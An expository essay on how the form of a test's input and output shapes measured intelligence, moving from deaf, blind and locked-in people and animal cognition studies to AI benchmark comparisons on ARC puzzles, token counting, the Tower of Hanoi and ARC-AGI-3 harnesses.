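Even a translation that seems as simple as signing the digits can make a memory test harder. People can usually hold more spoken digits in memory than signed ones, because signers rehearse them more slowly. A deaf woman who remembers five signed digits may therefore have as good a memory as a hearing woman who remembers six or seven spoken ones. Day and colleagues say that her score should not be compared with those of the hearing people on whom the test's scale is based. They also warn that the overall IQ score is not valid for some deaf people. The WAIS-5's separate nonverbal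 score is probably a better estimate for them, but they must still understand the instructions and may use language to work out the answers.

Examiners can usually give a blind person the spoken parts of a test and leave out the pictures, but they then learn little about how she reasons about space. Some tests replace the pictures with objects to feel. In one, the person copies a design using blocks whose sides are covered in different fabrics instead of the different colours a sighted person would use. The puzzle is otherwise the same, but a blind person has to feel the design piece by piece, while a sighted person sees most of it at once. She therefore has to remember more of the design, and her score depends more on memory. Test designers can deal with part of this by comparing blind people only with each other. The examiner then knows how good her score is for a blind person, but not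 how it compares with a sighted person's score on the coloured blocks.

If an examiner leaves out the verbal parts of an intelligence test for a deaf man and the picture parts for a blind woman, their total scores measure different abilities. He may well be the better reasoner, but comparing their totals can't show that.

### Knowing what an elephant looks like

Comparing blind and sighted people also shows how much of what people learn by sight can be learned in other ways. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The two groups' average sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

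Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, which is evidence against the explanation that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. If they did, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

Kim and colleagues think the blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that an ostrich has wings and feathers because it is a bird. Most blind participants said that a giraffe differs most in shape from a parrot and an ostrich. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inferring appearance from the kind of animal fails for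 colour because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

The method is sometimes more accurate than looking. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

The results do not rule out the philosopher John Locke's older explanation that a blind person knows roundness from touch, so a description of a round thing tells her something, while "white" is only a word to her. Molly Lewis and colleagues replied that blind people could pick up some of this knowledge from which words appear together in ordinary language, without reasoning about kinds of animal. The participants averaged more than 15 years of education and all attended the same convention, so other blind adults may know less, or different things.

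People born blind can also know a visual fact without using it much. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them. The differences between blind and sighted people are smaller for things they can hold. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* reports that blind people mimed animals and large objects less often than sighted people, but mimed objects they could handle just as often.

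These studies suggest that sight affects what a person knows much more than how well she reasons about it. A blind woman who picks the giraffe has reasoned sensibly from true beliefs about birds. If the question appeared on an intelligence test with "parrot" as the correct answer, she would lose a point because she had never seen an ostrich.

### When the body cannot answer

A missing output can be harder to notice than a missing input, because the person has no way to report it. In *locked-in syndrome*, damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, cuts the connections that carry commands from the brain to the muscles. The person is awake and can see and hear but cannot speak or move, though they can usually still blink and look up or down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had such a stroke in 1995. He wrote a book by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the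 alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

Like someone in a coma, a person in this state does not squeeze a doctor's hand when asked. José León-Carrión and colleagues surveyed 44 people with the syndrome in 2002 and found that diagnosis had taken two and a half months on average. In more than half the cases, a relative was the first to realise that the patient was conscious.

Some patients can answer by moving an eyelid, but others have no reliable movement at all. Doctors use the term *vegetative state* for people who open their eyes and have cycles of sleeping and waking but show no sign of awareness. They have traditionally made this judgment by looking for movement at the bedside. *Can she hear me?*, an article about what such patients may experience, describes movement as the only reliable proxy doctors had for the mental abilities they wanted to assess. When they saw no such movement,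 they concluded that the abilities were missing too.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a later review, reports that the two tasks increased blood flow in different regions of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

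Sceptics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger such a pattern automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full half-minute of each task and stopped when they told her to rest, which is hard to explain as a reflex. A few years later, members of the same group asked another apparently unresponsive patient questions about his life. With the scanner as his output channel, he answered by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking through his home for "no", or the reverse, and got five out of six right.

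Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for such patients on a much larger scale in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Six centres in several countries collected data on 353 adults with severe brain injuries between 2006 and 2023. Examiners first used a standard bedside scale to see whether each patient visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly. Within a week of that examination, the patients also received commands like "imagine opening and closing your hand" during a brain scan, an EEG (which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp), or both.

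| Bedside examination | Patients | Followed commands on the scan or EEG | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) | 181 (75%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) | 69 (62%) |

A quarter of the people who seemed unable to follow a command were therefore following one in their heads. The scan or EEG missed 62% of the patients in the lower row, who could demonstrably follow commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't. If the tests also missed 62% of the unresponsive patients who could follow commands, about 156 of the 241 had that ability. That number is only an illustration, since the two groups had different injuries and the calculation assumes that none of the 60 positive results was a mistake.

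Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand more than a bedside command does. A patient must remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes, whereas squeezing a hand once takes a second. Replacing a blocked output with a new one therefore changed what the test measured, as also happens when an examiner signs a list of digits.

The exact rate is uncertain. It ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different methods and recruited different kinds of patients. Scans and EEGs of the same people agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Patients' awareness often comes and goes, which could explain some of the disagreement. Occasional false positives would also cause disagreement, though the teams had set strict statistical limits to avoid them.

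Following a spoken command in a scanner requires understanding, memory and sustained attention, so a patient who does it has some cognitive function. The test doesn't show how intelligent she is, and a patient whose injury has also destroyed her hearing would fail it.

### Gibbons and strings

Animals cannot explain why they failed a test, so experimenters have to guess. Psychologists used to test apes and monkeys by tying food to the far end of a string, which the animal had to pull in. Gibbons did badly, and some researchers took this as a sign that they were less intelligent than other apes.

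Benjamin Beck noticed that the strings in these experiments lay flat on the ground. A gibbon's long, hooked fingers, which are excellent for swinging from branches, are poor at picking a thin string off a flat surface. In a study published in 1967, Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, and his gibbons pulled in the food without much trouble.

Beck slightly changed the means of response but not the problem, so the gibbons' earlier failures were very probably due to their hands. However, the task does not require much insight, because an animal that tugs a string and sees the food come closer has a good reason to tug again. The result removed the evidence that gibbons were unintelligent without establishing that they were as intelligent as chimpanzees.

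### One elephant out of three

In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal touches the mark on its own body, they conclude that it recognises itself. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants failed to recognise themselves, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food.

Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss thought the mirrors in earlier studies had been too small for an elephant and out of its reach. In 2006 they gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square, which the animals could walk up to and explore with their trunks. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the mark on her head. The other two examined their bodies in front of the mirror but did not touch their marks.

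This case is weaker than that of the gibbons. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* considers the finding very uncertain because it rests on a single elephant. The mirror was larger and easier to approach than before, and the elephants were different individuals, so it is unclear whether size made the difference. The two elephants that failed may also have recognised themselves but not cared about the mark, since elephants cover themselves in mud and dust every day.

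The mirror test also requires a body part that can reach the mark. Bottlenose dolphins and orcas have no arms, which is one reason researchers still dispute their results. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success in a novel transfer task*, tested elephants without a mirror. They had elephants step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person, which was impossible until the elephant stepped off the mat. The elephants stepped off much more often when they needed to than in a version where they did not. This suggests they understood that their weight was in the way, which is some awareness of their bodies, though not necessarily the ability that the mirror test is meant to measure.

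### Macphail's hypothesis

The British psychologist Euan Macphail went much further in the 1980s. He had looked for convincing evidence that one species was more intelligent than another and found none. He proposed that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence, which would make a goldfish as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He made an exception only for humans, because they have language.

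Macphail attributed the apparent differences to *contextual variables*. *Arthropod Intelligence?* explains that these are any factors other than intelligence that could make one species do better than another on the same problem, including its senses and how much it wants the reward. The gibbon's hands are an example. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), he also held that intelligent behaviour in animals consists mostly of learning which things go together, and that this learning works the same way in every species.

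Macphail's colleagues mostly disliked his null hypothesis. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". More recent critics have looked for differences that contextual variables cannot explain. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species differ in intelligence, and that animals can solve some problems using more than association. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions that monkeys and apes learn to sort pictures more quickly when they need to attend to only one feature, such as stripe width, but pigeons do not.

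If selective attention is part of intelligence, as a critic could argue, the pigeons' difficulty shows that Macphail's hypothesis is false. A defender could reply that selective attention is part of perception, which would make the difficulty one more contextual variable. The experiment can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about where intelligence begins.

Even with an agreed boundary, Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute. If pigeons fail a task that monkeys solve, the pictures may have been too small for them. If they still fail with larger pictures, they may not have been hungry enough, or pecking may have been the wrong response. Researchers can check each explanation, but there is always another. Thomas Zentall, whose own work found many similarities between pigeons and people, is sympathetic to Macphail. But he concedes in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that it may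 be impossible to prove the hypothesis false, because no one can be sure that all the conditions suit a species. He also thinks many of the supposed differences in kind may turn out to be differences in degree, while Macphail denied even differences in degree.

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested a partial remedy in the 1960s. An experimenter cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but can test both at many levels of hunger. If the fish does worse at every level, hunger is not the reason. Varying the size of the pictures and the type of response in the same way would make those explanations less plausible too. The method cannot rule out a variable that nobody has considered, and nobody seems to have considered the gibbon's thumb before Beck.

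## Experiments that give AI models the same problem in different forms

Researchers can give an AI model the same puzzle as a picture and then as rows of digits, and start the second attempt with no trace of the first. A pigeon or a person taking a test again may have learned from the first attempt or grown tired of the test. If the model and the puzzle stay the same, the difference between the two scores should show how much the harder form lowers performance.

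This method works only if both forms contain everything the solver needs, neither gives away part of the answer, and the solver has to give its answer in the same way both times. Small departures from these conditions are easy to miss. For example, an ARC puzzle written in digits contains everything in the picture, but the digits also have an order, with 7 larger than 3, that the colors they stand for don't have.

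### Firestone's rule

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) asked how to tell whether a machine's strange mistakes reflect a real difference from people or are only superficial. Performance is what a person or machine does on a test, and competence is the ability behind it. Firestone argued that researchers should match the limits on people's and machines' performance before judging competence.

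*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the rule as three requirements: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to the species taking it. With ARC puzzles, an experimenter could give a person the grids as digits, which would limit her like a language model. To adapt the task, the experimenter could let her paint the answer with a mouse while the model writes its answer as numbers.

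Early comparisons on ARC puzzles gave people and AI models the puzzles in different forms. In tests on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles sorted by the idea they test, such as "inside and outside", people saw pictures and GPT-4 received text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) pointed out that this might be unfair, and tested a version of GPT-4 that could process images on picture versions of the simplest puzzles. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and machines the same trials, and warns that a poor match can make a machine look better or worse than it is.

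Firestone's rule has the same weakness as Macphail's hypothesis about animals, because a defender of a machine can always suggest a limit that nobody has matched. Someone who blames a model's failure on its eyesight should therefore predict how the model will do when it gets help with seeing, and then test that prediction.

### Describing the pictures first

Wang and colleagues suspected that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, do badly on ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures. In their experiment, a model first described each image in words, one at a time so that no description could give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions.

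The three tests were Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. Mini-ARC has ARC-style puzzles on five-by-five grids. Bongard-LOGO has one group of drawings that share a concept and another group that lack it, and the model must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, six scenes show which objects make a board light up. For other collections of objects, the model must then answer that the board will light up, that it will stay dark, or that the evidence is not enough to tell.

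| Test | Model | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in size, but they mean different things because guessing would score differently on each test. The Mini-ARC figures correspond to 12 and 30 solved puzzles out of 149, and guessing would solve almost none, because the model has to fill in a whole grid. Bongard-LOGO has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. ACRE has three, so if each question counted separately and the answers were equally common, guessing would score about 33%. Under those assumptions, LLaVA-1.5 with its own descriptions did no better than chance.

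When GPT-4o described the ACRE scenes and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the score rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o working alone from the pictures. A tester who had seen only LLaVA-1.5's first score would have wrongly concluded that it could hardly reason about causes.

Wang and colleagues infer that perception explains most of the difference between the two models. That goes further than the scores allow, because they tried only half of the possible pairings:

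| | LLaVA-1.5 reasons | GPT-4o reasons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 describes | 34.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o describes | 82.5% | Not reported |

If the weak describer and the strong reasoner together had scored 40%, a better reasoner alone would have added only 5.5 points, compared with 48 for a better describer, and perception would clearly be the bottleneck. If they had scored 80%, perhaps because GPT-4o could spot a description that contradicted the others and work around it, improving either the describer or the reasoner would have closed most of the gap, and reasoning could just as accurately be called the bottleneck. Without that score, there is no unique way to divide the gap between the two abilities.

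### What else a description adds

Wang and colleagues write that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from easing the perceptual problem, since the rule is as hard to find as before. But the model also gets a second pass over each picture and more text to work with. In their formal definition, the model receives the descriptions along with the pictures, so it can still look at the pictures in the second stage. A control in which the model wrote equally long but unhelpful notes would show how much the extra work contributes.

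It also helped that the describing model was instructed to attend to what people naturally notice, such as objects with their colours and shapes. The instructions were the same for every puzzle in a test, so they weren't tailored to particular answers. But whoever wrote them knew that objects mattered in these tests, which is a mild version of the help that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter complained about in hand-made representations.

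Describing each picture separately can also make a puzzle harder. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) present an ARC solver that doesn't use a language model. They point out that moving a shape takes one step if the solver treats the shape as one object, but several if it treats the shape as separate cells. Their program therefore searches for the rule and a way to divide up the grid at the same time. A model that describes a picture before the rule is found has to divide it up without the rule as a guide, so the second stage could fail because a reasonable description divided the grid in an unhelpful way.

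A model that misdescribes a picture may still have seen it. A vision-language model usually contains an *image encoder*, a network that turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that receives those numbers. In 2025 Stephanie Fu and colleagues tested such models on visual tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer. The complete models did far worse than answers read directly from their encoders' numbers, which showed that the information had reached the model but the language part did not use it.

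If that also happens with puzzles, a description may help by putting the information into words, which the language model handles better. The original mistake would then count as one of perception if perception includes recognising objects and being able to reason about them, as Wang and colleagues use the word, but not if perception ends with the encoder's output.

### Counting only the first mistake

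Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for samples of 50 or 100 puzzles to find the cause of each failure. About 80% of failures came from perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a failure that began with a misread picture counts only as a perception error, even if the model would also have reasoned badly about the picture.

The table below regroups their counts. The last column covers only the puzzles without a perception error and gives the share of them that the model still got wrong.

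| Test and method | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct | Wrong despite no perception error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 39 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 62 | 9% |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 | 16% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with its own descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 | 28% |
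| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 41 | 18% |

On Mini-ARC, descriptions prevented 15 perception errors but produced only 7 more correct answers, because reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. GPT-4o probably reasoned as well as before, but it reached the reasoning step more often and still failed there on about half of the puzzles. Poor perception was the larger obstacle on this test, but even with perfect perception, GPT-4o might have failed about half of the puzzles.

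GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, so both were old when the experiment appeared in December 2025. The experiment also included no people, so it showed only that help with perception improves these models, not that perception explains the gap between models and people.

### ConceptARC in digits and in pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested stronger models on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each model received every puzzle once as digits and once as a picture, and had to state the rule in words and give the finished grid. They compared the models' answers with those of people who had seen the pictures.

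| Solver | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | Not tested |

o3 scored slightly higher than people on these puzzles when they were given as digits, but it could hardly solve them as pictures. The same model took both tests, so the 71.5-point gap cannot reflect a difference in general ability. Python helped o3 with pictures because it could write small programs to measure the image. With digits, o3's score fell slightly when it used Python.

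But the drop has more than one cause. The models had to write their answers as digits even when the puzzle came as a picture, whereas people painted theirs with an editing tool. A model given a picture therefore had to work out the size of the grid, which the models often got wrong, and translate colours into numbers.

The length of the answer also seems to matter. Counting puzzles often need only a short row of cells, and on these o3 with Python got 53% from pictures, against 61% for people. Puzzles about cleaning up a pattern require the solver to copy nearly the whole grid, and on these it got 23%, against 89% for people. It got only 47% on the cleanup puzzles even when the grids were given as digits. Beger and colleagues conclude that models have trouble producing complicated grids in either form.

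The rules that the models wrote down can also be scored, even when their grids are wrong. With pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced a correct grid for 5.8%. A score based on grids alone therefore underestimates what these models understood from pictures. But 40% is still far below what o3 achieved with digits, so scoring the rules instead of the grids does not remove that gap.

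With digits, the error was in the opposite direction. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but someone looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of it, because colours have no numerical order. Writing the colours as digits added a pattern that the puzzle's designers did not intend.

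Sorting these rules took human judgement, though four annotators agreed about 85% of the time. People might also take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, so only half of Firestone's rule has been applied here.

The study by Beger and colleagues also limits what Wang and colleagues can claim about published ARC scores. Wang's group says that most leading models take such tests as vision-language models, but Beger and colleagues report that nearly all ARC evaluations, including those in the ARC Prize competition, use digits. A model given only digits cannot have lost points by misreading a picture. It may have had trouble recovering two-dimensional shapes from lines of text, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but better image recognition would not have helped.

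### Is ARC a vision problem?

If shapes are hard to find in lines of text, a system that treats a grid as an image should have an advantage. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) tested this with a *vision transformer*, a neural network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, and treated each cell as a patch. According to a later team, the system could learn individual training puzzles but could not solve new ones.

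That later team, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), had more success in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. They placed each grid at different positions and sizes on a larger canvas and trained a small network, which used no words, to turn the first grid of a pair into the second. For each new puzzle, they trained the network a little more on that puzzle's examples, then took a vote among its answers to 510 differently placed versions of the test grid.

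They started with a plain network and added assumptions that suit images one at a time:

| Version of the network | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Treats the cells as one long line | 26.8% |
| Also knows each cell's row and column | 43.0% |
| Looks at patches that can cover several cells | 45.4% |
| Practises with grids in different positions | 48.3% |
| Practises with grids of different sizes | 54.5% |

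The visual assumptions doubled the score. Several such networks combined scored 60.4%, close to the 60.2% that Hu and colleagues cite for the average person. Their single network had 18 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has, and was trained only on ARC puzzles.

The order of the additions affects how much credit each one gets. Adding knowledge of rows and columns at the start raised the score by 16.2 points, but removing the two-dimensional version of that knowledge at the end lowered it by only 3.5, because the other assumptions could partly make up for it. Dividing a score between a describer and a reasoner involves the same difficulty.

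"Vision" has a narrow meaning in this work. The network receives a number for the colour of each cell, just as a language model does, so it never has to tell red from orange or find the edges of a cell in a photograph. Vision research contributes knowledge of geometry: which cells are neighbours, and that a shape remains the same shape when it moves or grows. Chollet would class this as core knowledge and count it among the system's priors. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge of geometry helps a great deal on ARC, but it does not show that seeing helps.

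It also shows that one network can do the whole job without separate stages for perceiving and reasoning, though separate stages can still help. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) separated inferring the rule from processing the grid in a similar network, and the combined system improved from 60.4% to 62.6%. The gain is small, but it came from dividing the work, which we wouldn't expect to help if thinking and perceiving were inseparable.

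A visual network may also depend more on the kind of puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC's ideas and tested both kinds of system on them. The network designed by Hu's group, newly trained on generated puzzles, got 17.59% of the grids right. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model that received the puzzles only as digits, got 63.48%. The network's results ranged from 38.53% on "inside and outside" puzzles, where it beat some much larger language models, to 0.10% on puzzles about putting things in order. Containment is easy to express as a relation between neighbouring cells, while sorting requires comparing objects anywhere in the grid.

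### The objection that ARC tests only perceptual abstraction

ARC's grids are small and use only ten colours to minimise perceptual difficulty, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). But Hu and colleagues describe many of the ideas in the puzzles, such as reflection and gravity, as inherently visual and physical. One could therefore object that ARC tests perceptual rather than conceptual abstraction.

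The success of visual assumptions supports this objection, as does the role of symmetry, containment and shape in so many ARC puzzles. But language models can now solve most of the original puzzles without seeing anything. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% on the first ARC set and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think more than 96%. The objection is largely right if "perceptual" means that the puzzles are about spatial patterns, but wrong if it means that they require sight. Reasoning about spatial patterns is still reasoning, and a blind geometer does it too. A more defensible objection is that a high ARC score is weak evidence of how well a system reasons about subjects with no spatial form, such as law.

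These high scores do not show whether the gap between digits and pictures has closed, because Beger and colleagues did not repeat their picture test on newer models, and Mondorf and colleagues gave their 2026 models only text. Image recognition has improved since o3, so a score of 5.6% is probably out of date. Testing one current model on the same puzzles in both forms would show whether a gap remains.

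Even with digits, a correct grid can make a model seem to understand a rule better than it does. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids for each puzzle instead of the usual one to three. The best model got 63.48% of the individual grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A copying mistake would spoil a set of ten just as a wrong rule would, so part of the gap may again come from the difficulty of writing long answers.

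### Letters inside tokens

Text is also an input channel, and it can obscure information. Before a language model receives a sentence, a program cuts it into chunks called *tokens* and replaces each one with a number. The word "strawberry" might become three tokens, for "str", "aw" and "berry", though the division differs between models. Nothing in the number for "berry" shows that it contains two r's. In 2024 many people noticed that leading chatbots said "strawberry" had two r's instead of three.

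The obvious test is to write the word as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, so that most letters become separate tokens. If the model now counts correctly, its earlier mistake came at least partly from the form of the question. Similarly, a person asked aloud how many r's the word has hears no letters, so she has to remember the spelling and then count.

Tokens only partly explain the errors, because many models that miscounted the letters could spell the word correctly when asked. They had learned the spelling from other text but did not use it when counting. Later models often write the word out letter by letter before they count, which helps because it separates the relevant parts of the problem, just as describing a picture can help with a puzzle. Whether this counts as overcoming a handicap or as reasoning well is partly a matter of definition, since intelligent people also often choose a better representation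 of a problem.

The symbols themselves can matter even when each one stands for exactly one thing. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with characters such as !, & and %. The puzzles were otherwise identical. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took each version twice:

| Puzzle set | Digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
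| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

A person who knew the colours only by name would find the task about as easy with @ for green as with 3. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had come to rely too heavily on the standard digits through training on ARC puzzles, and may have used numerical shortcuts. The new characters may also form different tokens, or the model may associate them with computer code. Shuffling which colour each digit stands for would help to separate these explanations, because the tokens would be as familiar as before.

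### The Tower of Hanoi

The clearest dispute about output began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles of increasing size to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

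One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. This method works for any number of discs, but each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest answer for n discs is 2ⁿ − 1 moves long.

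The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. For illustration, the table uses assumed values of 10 tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy on each move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Such a model would seem to fail somewhere above eight discs, though its ability to choose the next move never changed. In a reply published the same month, Alex Lawsen argued that the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models were allowed to write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost points for not solving them.

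The length limit explains the failures at 15 discs well, but not those at ten, where the answer needed only about 10,000 tokens and the limit was 64,000. Small errors that add up could explain some of the failures at ten discs. The Apple team also found that one model could produce about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet made a mistake within the first few moves of a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. The length of the answer cannot explain that difference, but training might, because the model may have seen the Tower of Hanoi much more often.

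Asking for a program instead of a list of moves also changes the test, from whether the model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake to whether it knows the procedure. The program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. The Apple team found that giving models the procedure did not help them much, which suggests that carrying it out was the main difficulty.

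Few people could dictate 1,023 moves without looking at the discs either, and nobody would conclude that they did not understand the puzzle. But serious reasoning, such as a long proof, also requires keeping track of many steps, so ignoring the failures altogether would be too generous. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, say that puzzles with such repetitive solutions test bookkeeping and bandwidth more than reasoning, and that very long answers make it hard to tell a failure of reasoning from a lack of room for the answer.

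Their own test, ProofGrid, keeps questions and answers to a few pages. Models write or check proofs in a simple notation, and a program ignores minor errors of form and finds the first serious mistake. This marking showed that leading models often had a good plan for a proof even when they wrote out the steps badly.

The form of the problem still mattered after the pictures and the long answers were removed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote invalid steps in their own proofs but recognised the same steps as invalid when they saw them in isolation, even though the notation was minimal. A tester's conclusion about whether such a model understands the rule it broke would therefore depend on whether the test asked only for proofs or only for judgements on single steps.

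## How the software around an AI model changes its measured intelligence

A language model can write a proof of a few pages in a single reply, but a long game takes hundreds of replies. The model itself does not change between replies, so it can use information about an earlier move only if its harness, the software around it, puts some record of that move into the next input. A score on a long game therefore always reflects both the model and some method of carrying its work from one reply to the next.

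Much of the evidence on how strongly the surrounding software affects a model's score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026 as the successor to its earlier puzzles.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells her what the actions do or how to win, so she has to find out by trying them. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what she learned in earlier ones.

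Nothing on the grid moves until the player acts. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers chose this turn-based form so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning, not perception. As in the older puzzles, people see colours, while a model receives a number for each cell.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions a typical successful person needed on a first attempt, divides it by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25% for the level. If the AI needed 100, it gets 1%. Private reasoning and running code do not count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, an AI that matched the human pace on the first three levels and failed the rest would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

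At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% and leading AI models 0.26%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so the 100% means some people can solve each game, not that the average person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

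### What the model keeps between moves

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, and each move begins the same way in both. The harness sends the model the current grid and a record of what has happened so far. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that names an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the reply can be ordinary text or follow a fixed format, and if the format is wrong, the harness requests another reply without using up a move. The game then returns a new grid.

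The harnesses differ in what goes into the model's next input:

- The *Standard harness* throws away the private reasoning. The model can leave itself notes in its visible reply, and the harness hands these back with the next grid.
- The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory functions that the model's own maker designed. For OpenAI's models, it hands back the private reasoning from earlier moves, in a form the testers cannot read. When the record grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version that preserves earlier work, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

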